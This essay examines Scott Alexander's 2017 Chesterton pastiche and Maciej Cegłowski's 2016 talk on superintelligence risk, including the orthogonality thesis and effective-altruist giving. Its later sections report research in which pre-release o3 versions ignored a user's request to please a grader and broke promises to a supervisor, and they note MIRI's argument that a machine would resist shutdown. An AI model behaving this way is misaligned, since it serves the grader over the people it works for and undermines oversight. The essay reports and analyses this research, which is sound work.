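# "G.K. Chesterton on AI Risk": Scott Alexander's 2017 Pastiche and Its Arguments

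## The 2016 talk and Scott Alexander's earlier writing on AI risk

*G.K. Chesterton On AI Risk* is a short essay that the American blogger Scott Alexander published on his blog, Slate Star Codex, on 1 April 2017. Alexander wrote it as a pastiche, or imitation, of the English writer G.K. Chesterton. As an April Fools' joke, he claims in an opening note that a reader who works at an Oxford library stumbled across an unknown Chesterton manuscript, which he has "faithfully transcribed". The essay nevertheless makes a serious argument against a talk that the web developer Maciej Cegłowski gave in October 2016, in which he criticized people who worry that very intelligent machines could wipe out humanity.

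Scott Alexander is the pen name of a psychiatrist who started Slate Star Codex in 2013. Chesterton (1874–1936) wrote novels, newspaper columns, detective stories and books in defence of Christianity. His favourite device was the paradox, in which he took a commonplace and showed that its opposite made better sense. Chesterton died before the first electronic computers, so Alexander brought thinking machines into the essay through Samuel Butler, a Victorian novelist who speculated that machines were evolving and might one day supplant people. Alexander calls those who worry about AI "Butlerites", or followers of Butler, and calls Cegłowski, who runs a bookmarking website, "the Polish bookmark magnate".

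The danger the Butlerites fear is now called AI risk, the possibility that very capable AI systems will cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction. The usual worry is about superintelligence, a machine far better than any human at nearly all intellectual tasks. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for this worry in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paper clips as possible. It would kill people without any hostility toward them, because their bodies contain iron that could be made into paper clips.

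### Cegłowski's talk

Cegłowski spoke at Web Camp Zagreb on 29 October 2016 and put the text on his website, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence* (2016), with the subtitle "The Idea That Eats Smart People". He begins in 1945, when American physicists asked whether the first atomic bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They did the analysis and found a satisfactory margin of safety, and they could trust it because they understood nuclear reactions fairly well. Machine intelligence, he says, raises a similar question about a runaway reaction. He then sets out Bostrom's case in six premises:

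1. Thinking minds exist, so minds are possible.
2. The brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle do what it does.
3. There are many possible minds, and no physical law puts the ceiling at the human level.
4. Computers can still become much smaller and faster.
5. A machine mind would run at the speed of electronics, and could redesign itself without years of schooling.
6. Whatever goals an AI had, it would want to improve itself.

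Together, the six premises suggest that a machine that reaches human level may go far beyond it. Cegłowski illustrates this with a joke-telling robot. While its makers are home for the weekend, it rewrites itself until it is tens of thousands of times funnier than anyone who ever lived, and all of humanity dies laughing. The premises lead only to a very powerful machine. To conclude that it would be disastrous, one must also claim that its goals won't resemble ours unless somebody takes care to put ours in, and Cegłowski adds this claim right after the robot example. He also compares such an AI to a genie from folklore, which is all-powerful and grants wishes so literally that the results are disastrous.

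Before he argues against any of this, he explains why he distrusts his own reaction to it. In his twenties he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to a late-night radio show about conspiracies, and would pull over under a streetlight, sure that a UFO was about to abduct him. He learned that he was very easy to persuade, so he was delighted to find Scott Alexander's essay on what Alexander calls "epistemic learned helplessness". Alexander had noticed that he believed every crackpot history he read, then believed the rebuttal, and so on. Since the histories contradicted one another, Alexander concluded that he couldn't trust his own sense of being convinced.

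Cegłowski generalizes this into a distinction between the inside view and the outside view. In his example, people in funny robes come to your door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years and that humanity must prepare. If you take the inside view, you examine their arguments, asking how they know and why the UFO is coming. They have an answer to everything, and after an hour you are utterly persuaded. If you take the outside view, you judge the claim by what it resembles and how similar claims have turned out. These people wear robes, live in a remote compound and speak in unison, so you conclude that they are a cult.

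The example is loaded, since cultists at the door do not generally have irrefutable arguments, but it raises a fair question about how much weight to give the outside view. The answer depends on how well a person can tell a sound argument from a merely clever one, and Alexander had admitted in print that, on some subjects at least, he couldn't.

Cegłowski argues from both views. Most of his eleven arguments on the substance use jokes to make a point. Some question whether intelligence brings power. He says that Stephen Hawking could not have talked a cat into a carrier, that Einstein would have had to wrestle it, and that Australian troops with machine guns lost a war against emus in the 1930s. Others question how quickly an AI could improve itself. AI was advancing in 2016 because researchers trained relatively simple neural networks on huge amounts of data, and Cegłowski saw nothing in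 such a system that it could keep adjusting to make itself more intelligent. He adds that children need years of contact with the world before they can think well, and that Intel's best chip designers, stranded on a desert island, would need centuries to make a chip because much of what we call intelligence belongs to a whole civilisation.

He also doubts that anyone can define intelligence well enough to say whether it can be maximised. He rejects the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He thinks complex minds are likely to have complex motives and need not be ambitious. His example is a former roommate, the smartest person he ever met, who lay about playing World of Warcraft.

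Under the heading of "Slavic pessimism", Cegłowski points out that people can't build a secure webcam, so they have little hope of writing flawless ethics into a self-improving machine at the first attempt. That may well be true, but it fits oddly with his other arguments because it casts doubt on the proposed solution and will make anyone who already fears such a machine more afraid.

The second half of the talk makes the "outside" arguments, which are about what the belief does to people who hold it. Cegłowski says believers multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities until no other problem seems worth working on. He is Polish, and he compares this to the communist promise that everyday life would improve once the world had been fixed. He calls the belief a religion, with a machine that has all the attributes of God, several routes to immortality and an urgent need for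 money. He also complains that rich men in Silicon Valley have begun to act like the scheming superintelligence they imagine, which he calls "AI cosplay". His favourite example is Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator.

These complaints bear on more than one question. If a belief looks like a religion, that is some evidence that people hold it for bad reasons, and so a reason to doubt it. But making wealthy men behave like film villains is a reason to dislike a belief's effects, even if the danger is real.

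At the end Cegłowski returns to the physicists of 1945. He says worrying about superintelligence is as if they had thought only about the atmosphere catching fire and forgotten that they were also making nuclear weapons. For him, the pressing problems are surveillance and people who use machine learning to exploit other people. He credits John Rich with the line that cholera will kill a good many people if everyone "contemplates the infinite instead of fixing the drains".

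### What Alexander had already written

By then Alexander had been making the opposite case for some time. In *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015) he recalls becoming interested around 2007, when the usual response was "come back when anyone believes this besides random Internet crackpots". Then Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said they were concerned, and the response became that no real expert agreed. So he compiled a list of experts who did, among them Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Shane Legg, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind. He ended it with two pioneers of computing, Alan Turing and I.J. Good. Such a list is itself an outside-view argument, because it relies on what sort of people accept the reasoning rather than on the reasoning.

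*No Time Like the Present for AI Safety Work* (2015) presents Alexander's inside-view argument in five steps. Humanity will eventually create human-level AI, if it doesn't blow itself up first. Progress will then continue to far above human level. Such an AI will eventually be so powerful that our existence depends on whether its goals fit ours. Useful research on that problem is possible now. We should therefore probably start now. Alexander put his confidence in each of the first three steps above 95%, and in each of the last two at around 50%. Multiplying the first three gives at least an 85% chance that the danger will arise at some point, while multiplying all five gives the practical conclusion a probability between a fifth and a quarter. He spent most of the post on the two less certain steps. He argued that some problems affect such broad classes of mind that people can study them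 before anyone knows how an advanced AI will work.

One of Alexander's examples was what he called the "Evil Genie Effect". Computers do what you say rather than what you mean, so an AI ordered to end world hunger might kill everyone who is starving. Cegłowski compared superintelligence to a genie the following year, after Alexander had already used the image to explain the danger.

In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), Alexander addressed the worry that a "Dr. Evil" might get control of a superintelligence. He replied that if anyone could control the first one, humanity would be doing better than it had any right to expect. His *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), the plainest of these pieces, goes through a newcomer's doubts one at a time, such as whether this is just science fiction, whether it is too early to worry, and whether one couldn't just keep the machine off the internet. An editor later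 added a note that the piece is several years out of date but still a solid introduction for laymen.

*Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), which Alexander published two months before the pastiche, describes a gathering of AI researchers, economists and philosophers in California. He called it partly a coming-out party for AI safety research. One speaker told of a postdoc who had studied the subject in secret, for fear of his professor, and then learned that the professor was secretly studying it too. If the story is typical, many researchers already felt the embarrassment that Cegłowski wanted people to feel, and were trying to get over it.

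### The persuasion experiment

While drafting the FAQ, Alexander began to wonder whether essays like it did any good. In *AI Persuasion Experiment*, posted in September 2016, he told readers he was trying to write a persuasive essay on AI risk and first wanted to know whether somebody else's was better. He asked them to read one essay and answer some questions.

About three thousand people took part. The last digit of each reader's birth date decided which of five essays they got. Four were about AI risk: one from the blog Wait But Why, a draft of Alexander's own FAQ, and pieces by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The control was an essay by the physicist Sean Carroll about whether we live in a simulation. Alexander removed the authors' names, and only about a tenth of readers were fairly sure who had written their essay. The main question, which he had chosen in advance, was how concerned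 readers were about AI risk on a scale of one to ten.

Alexander reported the findings in *AI Persuasion Experiment Results*, five days before Cegłowski spoke in Zagreb. Average concern rose by about 0.5 points. The four AI essays differed significantly from the control but not from one another. Among readers who knew only a little about the subject, concern rose by 0.8 points, which Alexander did not think very different from the rest. When he asked everyone again a month later, about two thirds of the effect remained. He concluded that trying to persuade people might have "a modest but useful effect".

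Even the half-point change may overstate the arguments' effect, because it compares answers before and after reading, and some of it had other causes. One commenter found that about 50% of the control group had also become more concerned, against 62 to 64% of those who read about AI. Another suspected that people may raise their answers out of politeness when a writer they like is plainly trying to convince them. Alexander replied that some control readers hadn't realised they were in a control group, and that he had skipped the first questionnaire for half the sample so that they would have no earlier number to raise. He accepted that his readers were "heavily selected for liking my writing", and only about 2% of them had never heard of the debate.

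Drop-out is a smaller worry. By one reader's count, 3,627 people answered the first survey and 2,347 answered the second, a loss of more than a third. That could distort the estimate of how long the effect lasted, but it can't affect the rise on the first day.

Alexander was looking for persuasive forms of writing, and had found no clear difference in persuasiveness between a chatty illustrated blog post, a set of questions and answers, and a rather academic essay. He never tested the pastiche the same way, so it is unknown whether Chesterton's voice changed more minds than his own.

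### The sober reply

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley organisation that works on making advanced AI safe, published a reply to Cegłowski before the pastiche appeared. This was Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence*, dated 13 January 2017. Gray goes through the whole talk in order and replies to eleven inside-view arguments and eleven outside-view ones. He compliments Cegłowski on laying out Bostrom's case well but corrects the sixth premise, saying Bostrom claims only that self-improvement would help with many different goals, not that every intelligent machine will want to improve itself.

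Many of Gray's replies are short and practical. A machine without a body could hire someone online to put a cat in a carrier. Cegłowski's lazy roommate shows that unambitious minds are possible, but engineers find it easier to specify a machine that maximises something than one that stops when it has done enough.

Gray is less convincing on the outside view. He grants that sounding crankish is some evidence against a claim, but holds that it hardly matters once you have heard the arguments. He adds that people can use outside-view reasoning just as easily against unusual claims that are true. If the crop scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, a sceptic could have dismissed him because almost nobody does. This is a good point against relying on the outside view alone, but it doesn't quite answer Cegłowski's worry about listeners who can't tell whether the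 arguments they have heard are any good.

Gray ends with five propositions, and says that if he stopped believing any one of them, he would be much more sympathetic to Cegłowski. The first is that a mind can grow in power without growing in benevolence. Eleven weeks later, Alexander had his Chesterton defend a very similar claim, using Alexander the Great and Isaac Newton as examples.

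## The post's arguments about intelligent machines

Alexander's Chesterton makes two arguments about the machines themselves before he turns to the people who fear superintelligence. He argues that people shouldn't disbelieve an idea just because it resembles a fairy tale, and that a brilliant mind may well care about only one thing.

### Resemblance to a fairy tale

Writing as Chesterton, Alexander starts with Cegłowski's remark that "there is something unpleasant about AI alarmism as a cultural phenomenon", which Cegłowski thinks should make us hesitate to take it seriously. Alexander answers that Jeremiah's neighbours no doubt found it unpleasant when he prophesied the fall of Jerusalem, and that St Paul's message didn't please everyone either. He concludes that perhaps we should take unpleasant people more seriously.

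This reply is weak. We remember Jeremiah because Jerusalem fell, as he had predicted, but many other people have annoyed their neighbours with strange claims and been wrong, including the crackpots whose histories once convinced Alexander. The reply also mixes two meanings of "unpleasant". Jeremiah's hearers disliked his message, whereas Cegłowski dislikes how believers in AI risk behave and asks what kind of person the belief turns you into.

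Alexander's Chesterton makes his better argument next, starting with an explanation of the inside and outside views. He says that Cegłowski, taking the outside view, finds that thinking machines resemble "a genie from folklore". Chesterton accepts the comparison and complains only that Cegłowski hasn't followed it to its conclusion, because "such fairy tales inevitably come true". As examples, he says that Magellan sailed further than Sinbad, that Henry Fleuss, a Victorian inventor of diving equipment, matched a character in the *Arabian Nights* who could breathe underwater, and that the Wright brothers flew higher than any magic carpet. He adds that if there are no genies yet, our inventors should be ashamed of themselves.

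Cegłowski used the genie for a different purpose, to illustrate the danger of wishes granted too literally. Alexander had also used a genie to make this point. In the text on Idle Words, the genie appears while Cegłowski is still explaining Bostrom's case, before he mentions the two views. When he takes the outside view, he looks for signs of a cult, and then at what believers do.

The post ends by scolding anyone who says thinking machines will never exist "because they remind him too much of God". Cegłowski compares the imagined superintelligence to God at some length, but he also grants that such machines are possible in principle.

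Still, many people do dismiss AI risk because it sounds like a myth, so the argument is worth testing even if Cegłowski isn't quite its target. Its best line contrasts Leonardo da Vinci, who designed flying machines that never flew, with Daedalus, who in Greek myth escaped from Crete on wings he made. Alexander's Chesterton thinks it reasonable to doubt the Wright brothers because Leonardo failed, but "it is madness to say they will never fly because Daedalus could".

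I think this is right about flight. We learn that something is hard when a capable engineer tries it and fails, but we learn nothing about aerodynamics when a poet imagines somebody succeeding. We can, however, learn something from a myth about the people who make a prediction. If people have always liked stories about flying, some of them will believe they are about to fly whether or not they are, so their confidence should impress us less.

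How much less? Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 80% of false predictions about technology resemble a myth, and that 40% of true ones do. Resemblance is then half as common among true predictions as among false ones, so finding it should halve the odds that a prediction is true:

odds after = odds before × (0.4 ÷ 0.8)

Someone who began at 50% should drop to 33%, and someone who began at 90% should drop only to about 82%. Resemblance would have to be ninety-nine times as common among false predictions as among true ones to bring a person from 50% down to 1%. That is hard to believe, since the true ones include aeroplanes and submarines.

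Cegłowski could answer that he has eleven outside-view arguments rather than one, but they aren't independent. If they were, and each halved the odds, together they would cut the odds by a factor of about two thousand. MIRI pointed out in its reply to the talk that beliefs often cluster because similar principles lie behind them. Anyone who expects a machine with godlike abilities will naturally expect it to do things like cure death, so counting immortality as a separate reason for doubt comes close to counting the same reason twice.

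My numbers may understate how often true predictions resemble myths. People tell stories about things they want, and inventors try to make things people want, so true predictions may resemble myths as often as false ones do. In that case, resemblance would not be evidence for or against a prediction. It would count in a prediction's favour, as "inevitably come true" implies, only if true predictions resembled myths more often than false ones do.

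Alexander's Chesterton picks only tales that came true, so he doesn't show how often such tales do. That would require also counting the wonders nobody has built, such as Queen Mab and Jack Frost, who appear in the same part of the post. Chesterton's examples also concern abilities rather than warnings. Aeroplanes show that engineers can sometimes build what storytellers imagine, but a person worried about AI also has to show that the machine will have the genie's drawbacks.

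Oddly, Alexander doesn't use the best example for his purpose, which is in Cegłowski's talk. Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to the alchemists, who would search it for the philosopher's stone, the substance that turns base metals into gold. They would find that we can now make gold from other metals, but that we aren't very excited about it because the gold is radioactive. The legend came true, but the same knowledge also lets us make a metal that can destroy a city, a danger that nobody had thought to include in the legend.

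MIRI had already brought up the Wright brothers in the same reply. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wrights because of that history, rather than because of physics and engineering, would have lost. MIRI made a similar point about religion and medicine. Both promise to heal the sick, and medicine can actually do it. Alexander's Chesterton puts this more memorably when he mocks people who think the stories of Asclepius, the Greek god of healing, disprove Pasteur.

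A reader who can't judge the arguments for AI risk can't follow MIRI's advice to look past their strangeness. Such a reader has only the halved odds to go on, and these justify some extra doubt but not dismissal.

In 2016 Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Ten years later, language models fix faults in real software on their own and reason through hard science questions. Researchers can now run experiments to see what such a model does when its instructions and rewards conflict.

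*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports something like a genie's behavior in unfinished versions of o3, an OpenAI model. In one transcript, chosen as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number. The model could also see data showing that an automatic grader rewarded even numbers, and it explicitly set the request aside to satisfy the grader. A genie in folklore takes a wish too literally, whereas this model disregarded a clear request, so more careful wording wouldn't have helped.

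### Single-minded genius

Cegłowski's case against the orthogonality thesis is about motives. According to the thesis, a mind's intelligence, or how good it is at getting what it wants, is separate from its final goals, the things it wants for their own sake. Almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, so a superintelligence could want only paper clips. As Cegłowski puts it, you could have a rewarding conversation about Shakespeare with this machine and it would still turn your body into paper clips.

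In the Idle Words text, Maciej Cegłowski rejects the idea that a complex mind could have simple motivations. He writes that "complex minds are likely to have complex motivations", and that this may be part of what it means to be intelligent. He expects the paperclip maximiser to spend its time writing poems about paper clips or arguing on a paper-clip forum.

The word "likely" matters because the thesis is about which minds are possible, so it could be true even if nearly all clever minds had complicated motives. The thesis takes away the hope that enough intelligence would bring decent aims with it, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be dangerous.

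MIRI observes that complex goals need not be humane, so they are no reassurance. A machine whose goals involved poetry, chess and paper clips might still have a use for our iron. MIRI adds that a machine will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running. A machine with a hundred goals therefore has as much reason as a paperclip maximiser to stop people from switching it off.

Alexander's Chesterton reverses Cegłowski's claim. He says he is a dullard himself and finds paper clips strangely uninteresting. Even the slowest villager, he argues, fits milking, prayers, a song and some courting into one morning, and "It is only the genius who limits himself to a single mania." He says Alexander the Great would still have been conquering at a hundred and twenty, Samuel Johnson kept composing verse on his deathbed, and Isaac Newton never fell in love, having devoted himself first to the calculus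 and later to the Royal Mint. He concludes that if one prodigy can spend his life making guineas, another might make paper clips.

The joke is very good, and it would refute the claim that brilliant people always have broad interests. But Cegłowski only said "likely", and three examples can't show what is likely. We would need to know how common obsession is among clever people and among everyone else. Famous people are a poor sample, because people who devote their lives to one pursuit are more likely to become famous for it.

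The examples also don't fit very well. Johnson compiled a dictionary and was one of the great talkers of his age. The post already gives Newton two careers, and he also spent decades on alchemy and wrote at great length about theology and biblical prophecy. Alexander could have found the alchemy in the talk he was answering, where Cegłowski calls Newton a great alchemist.

One might reply that Newton had a single goal in all this work, to read God's mind in nature, metals and scripture. If so, we can't tell how many goals a person has by counting their activities, and this weakens Cegłowski's argument as well.

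MIRI uses the example of a business to argue that a mind can be complex in everything it does while its final goal stays simple. A company might try to maximise its net present value, which is roughly what all its expected future profits are worth today. Pursuing this simple goal may take thousands of people and a great deal of planning. Real companies rarely pursue it so purely, since managers have aims of their own, but the argument only requires that the example make sense.

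MIRI answers the poems in the same way. A machine that ranks plans by how many paper clips it expects from each will choose building a paper-clip factory over writing poetry, however eloquently somebody argues for the poetry. MIRI also accepts that engineers could build a machine whose goals shift with time and circumstance, and that people often seem to work this way. So the argument shows that a single-minded superintelligence is possible, but not how likely we are to build one.

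Readers of the Slate Star Codex post argued in the comments about its example of geniuses. One accepted that geniuses tend to pursue a single goal fanatically, but thought that anything worth calling superintelligent would find a way to avoid this failing. MugaSofer replied that this wasn't a mainstream argument for AI risk, and that Alexander had probably invented it because it sounded like Chesterton. Semiel agreed that the example of geniuses was no positive reason to fear AI, but thought it refuted one reassuring counterargument, that a smart AI would figure out it was misaligned, meaning that its goals were not the ones its makers intended. Semiel argued that if intelligence corrected such mistakes, we shouldn't see smart people with badly misdirected aims, and "we see that all the time".

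I think semiel has found the best use for the argument. A clever machine might well notice that its makers had wanted something else, but the argument also has to give it a reason to care. We consider a lifelong obsession with paper clips a failing because we judge it by human standards, but a machine that wanted only paper clips would consider it a failing to lose interest in them.

### Evidence on intelligence and single-mindedness

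The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) tried to investigate whether cleverer minds tend to be more single-minded, which is partly an empirical question. He noticed that the usual story about misaligned AI assumes a machine that pursues one goal with complete consistency, while people, the cleverest creatures we know, are "a hot mess" by comparison. He therefore proposed that as agents become more intelligent, they behave less coherently.

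To test this, he recruited fourteen acquaintances who had or were working towards PhDs, most of them with research experience in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, sixty entities in all. Five volunteers ranked all sixty by intelligence. Six others ranked them by coherence, based partly on how well the pursuit of a single fixed goal could explain an entity's behaviour. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell them his hypothesis, and nobody ranked the entities on both qualities.

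In each category, the entities that one group ranked as more intelligent tended to be those that the other group ranked as less coherent. That held for people too, which is the opposite of what Alexander's Chesterton says about geniuses and country dullards. But this was a small survey of the experimenter's friends, and he calls it a pilot. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may not all have understood coherence the same way. They may also have mistaken plans they didn't understand for a lack of plans. He suggests that a crow may be as coherent as a sea anemone, and that we understand less of what the crow is doing.

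Even if the pattern is real, it offers limited reassurance. Sohl-Dickstein treats an agent's effective power as roughly its total ability multiplied by the fraction of that ability it applies coherently. In a hypothetical case where ability rose tenfold while the coherent fraction halved, the agent would become five times as effective.

Three years later he and several co-authors replaced opinions with measurements. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave AI models the same task at least thirty times and split their errors into two parts:

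error = bias² + variance

Bias is the consistent part of the error, and variance is the scatter from one attempt to the next. A model that picks the same wrong answer every time has only bias. They define "error-incoherence" as variance divided by total error, so it runs from 0, when every mistake is consistent, to 1, when mistakes have no pattern.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The clearest finding was that the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance. Long attempts were much less consistent than short attempts at the same question, although about equally accurate, so the pattern wasn't only due to hard questions taking longer.

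Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Bias fell faster than variance as model size increased, which suggests that the models learned the correct target before they learned to move towards it reliably.

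Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like a machine pursuing a goal nobody trained it to have. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Their conclusion arguably lends some support to Cegłowski, who predicted poems about paper clips.

Error-incoherence supports only limited conclusions because it measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the total amount of error. If one model has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, and its successor has 1 of each, total error falls from 10 to 2 but error-incoherence rises from 10% to 50%. A machine that almost never failed at what it was trying to do could therefore still get a high score. The method also needs a known right answer, so it can't easily detect a hidden goal.

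The researchers also acknowledge that bias can come either from a model's failure to learn what its training rewards or from training that rewards the wrong thing. They believe their tasks contained little of the second kind. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that this bias would come to dominate, because the other errors shrink as models improve.

Højmark and colleagues studied this kind of case. Companies train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores a model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it expects the grader to reward, which the researchers call reward-seeking. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two can't be told apart by the model's behavior.

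To separate them, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership prefers finishing the task. They used documents because a model might disbelieve such a claim in its instructions, or recognise a test. Then they gave both copies a coding job that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

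| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

So whether the late version kept its word depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. On a separate set of fourteen coding tests, the influence of the grader's preferences also tended to grow during training, while preferences unrelated to the grader mattered about as much as before. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released.

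A plausible reason for the trend is that pleasing the grader works on every task, while most other habits help only on some. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model of this in which reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a more general way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common.

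*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the document experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the same effect. One failed replication on a different model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers.

These findings are compatible with the hot-mess results, because a model can be consistent about whom it tries to please and still be erratic on a long, difficult problem. They also give little support to either side's view of genius. When Højmark and colleagues changed what the late version of o3 had learned about its grader, its behavior changed even though it was no more or less intelligent than before.

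## The post's arguments about people who fear AI

Alexander's Chesterton next reports Cegłowski as saying that people who fear thinking machines are megalomaniacal sociopaths who use the danger as an excuse to avoid the real work of improving the world. Cegłowski's actual talk, posted on Idle Words, is only slightly milder. He calls the plan to design a godlike machine "megalomaniacal", says that Silicon Valley's believers seem to work from a "quasi-sociopathic checklist", and dismisses saving all future humanity as "a cop-out".

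Cegłowski's insults are aimed at an argument built on enormous numbers and tiny probabilities. He quotes a passage in which Bostrom compares all the happiness in one life to a teardrop of joy, and says that the teardrops from the lives at stake could refill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. By this reasoning, even a tiny chance of securing that much happiness would outweigh any good a person could do about malaria, war or starving children. Cegłowski also lives in California, which he says has the highest poverty rate in the United States, and he sees his rich industry doing nothing for the poor people around it.

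A donor needs to know the chance that one more donation will avert the danger. That chance may be tiny even if the danger is nearly certain, so Alexander's earlier estimate that the danger has at least an 85% chance of arising wouldn't by itself rebut the charge that he relies on tiny probabilities. In the post, he answers with examples of generous believers and doesn't argue about the numbers.

First, though, the post misattributes a quotation. In its version of the talk, the lords of a "valley of silicon" see the world's misery, decide that machines are more interesting, and leave the poor to die of disease. The post has Cegłowski explain this by calling them a "predominantly male gang of kids, mostly white". Those words come from Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, in a conversation with President Obama that *WIRED* put online on 12 October 2016, according to MIT News. ETCentric's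 *President Obama and MIT Media Lab Director Talk Future of AI* shows that Ito was describing the people "building the core computer science around AI", a phrase the post replaces with an ellipsis. Ito worried that these young men expected machines to sort out politics and society for them, so if anything they feared AI too little. Cegłowski credits Ito properly, but even before Alexander's post he had turned the remark against people who worry about AI, specifically those who want to take over the world before a superintelligence can.

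### The gifts to fight malaria

The post describes two rich or influential Butlerites and one obscure one. "Lord Gates" has given two billion pounds to fight malaria and "developed a rather effective vaccine". Holden Karnofsky founded an organisation that moved sixty million pounds to the same cause. An unnamed doctor, plainly Alexander himself, gave seventy-five hundred pounds to a malaria charity the previous year.

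The first two claims are roughly right. The Gates Foundation (2005) announced grants of $258.3 million for a malaria vaccine, new drugs and mosquito control. That single announcement amounts to about a tenth of two billion pounds. (Alexander may have changed dollars to pounds to suit his narrator.) The drug company GlaxoSmithKline deserves more of the credit for the vaccine, which it developed with the foundation's support, and "rather effective" is generous. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Malaria vaccine*, written while trials were under way, reported that the vaccine seemed to prevent severe symptoms in half of those who received it and needed to do better before wide use.

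Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which studies charities and recommends a few to donors. "Moved" is accurate because most of the money belonged to other people. The largest donor was Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' *Against Malaria Foundation* (2016) records a grant of $22,845,518 to a charity that buys mosquito nets, and Good Ventures' *Against Malaria Foundation* (2017) records another $15,080,000. Those two grants come to about half of sixty million pounds. GiveWell tracked $88.6 million going to all its recommended charities in 2016, but that total includes money for work on other problems.

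The timing of the gifts matters more than their size. Cegłowski predicts that people will stop caring about malaria once they believe in superintelligence, so gifts they made before then are not evidence against him. Gates made the 2005 grants about ten years before he spoke publicly about AI, and Karnofsky was still criticising MIRI's case in 2012, five years after he started GiveWell. Later gifts are better evidence. Cheney (2018), in *Q&A*, reported that Gates had announced commitments including $1 billion for malaria research and development, and Pharmaceutical Technology reports a pledge of $912 million for 2026 to 2028 against AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria together. Gates's beliefs about AI haven't stopped him giving to fight malaria. Alexander also made his own gift well after he came to believe in superintelligence.

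One reader of Slate Star Codex thought the passage about the doctor spoiled the illusion and should be cut. Alexander replied that he needed it for a later point about cholera, and that he didn't want critics to say he had "just cherry-picked a few rich people". The doctor is Alexander himself, and adding one person to a sample of two does little to answer that criticism. But a few examples are enough to refute the claim that nobody who takes superintelligence seriously will work on anything else. Cegłowski could only reply that such people behave better than their own calculations imply they should.

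His complaint about California still stands, however, because a mosquito net in Malawi doesn't house anyone in San Francisco. Alexander and Karnofsky were both prominent in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good, and they would defend sending the money abroad because a dollar usually does more for the very poorest. Effective altruism probably also explains why the same people gave to malaria charities and worried about AI. If so, the gifts show that one person can have both concerns, but not that fear of AI makes anyone generous.

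The post's Chesterton then promises to eat his hat if the "hardest-headed critic" has given as much as the doctor. A footnote dated the next day reads, "Mr. Ceglowski wants to clarify that he does in fact give to charity". A commenter called HaltingProblem added that Cegłowski had directed $20,000 of prize money to a homeless shelter in San Francisco, but wasn't sure whether the promise now applied.

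Street Sheet's *Prank on techies helps homeless community* reports that the start-up investor Y Combinator let users of its message board vote on which very young companies it should fund. Cegłowski entered Pinboard, his seven-year-old, profitable bookmarking site, as a protest, and it won almost twice as many votes as the runner-up. Y Combinator tried to disqualify him, gave way after an outcry, and at his request sent the money to the Coalition on Homelessness, a campaigning organisation rather than a shelter. The Coalition spent the money partly on extra staff hours and on Street Sheet, its newspaper. Nobody there knew why the cheque had come. Cegłowski later invited the Coalition's director to speak at a meeting he had organised, but didn't tell her he was behind the donation, because he couldn't think of a way to take credit that didn't feel "smarmy or self-serving". Sam Altman, Cegłowski's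 favourite example of AI cosplay, ran Y Combinator at the time.

So Alexander bet his hat on the private giving of a man who kept quiet about it. Alexander would probably win, since the $20,000 came from Y Combinator and had nothing to do with malaria, though Cegłowski could have kept it. But the bet was not a good argument. Even if Cegłowski had never given any money, he might still be right that fear of AI draws people away from the poor.

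Alexander made the same case in his own voice in "In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism," a November 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten, the successor to Slate Star Codex. The movement was in trouble because a jury had just convicted one of its largest donors, the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud, and OpenAI's board, which included two people with ties to the movement, had fired Altman and then taken him back. Alexander credited effective altruists with saving about 200,000 lives, and also listed their work on farm animals and AI safety. This is a stronger reply than the pastiche's because it counts what the movement achieved and doesn't depend on what its critics give. But a critic can accept the number and still ask how many more lives the money spent on AI would have saved elsewhere.

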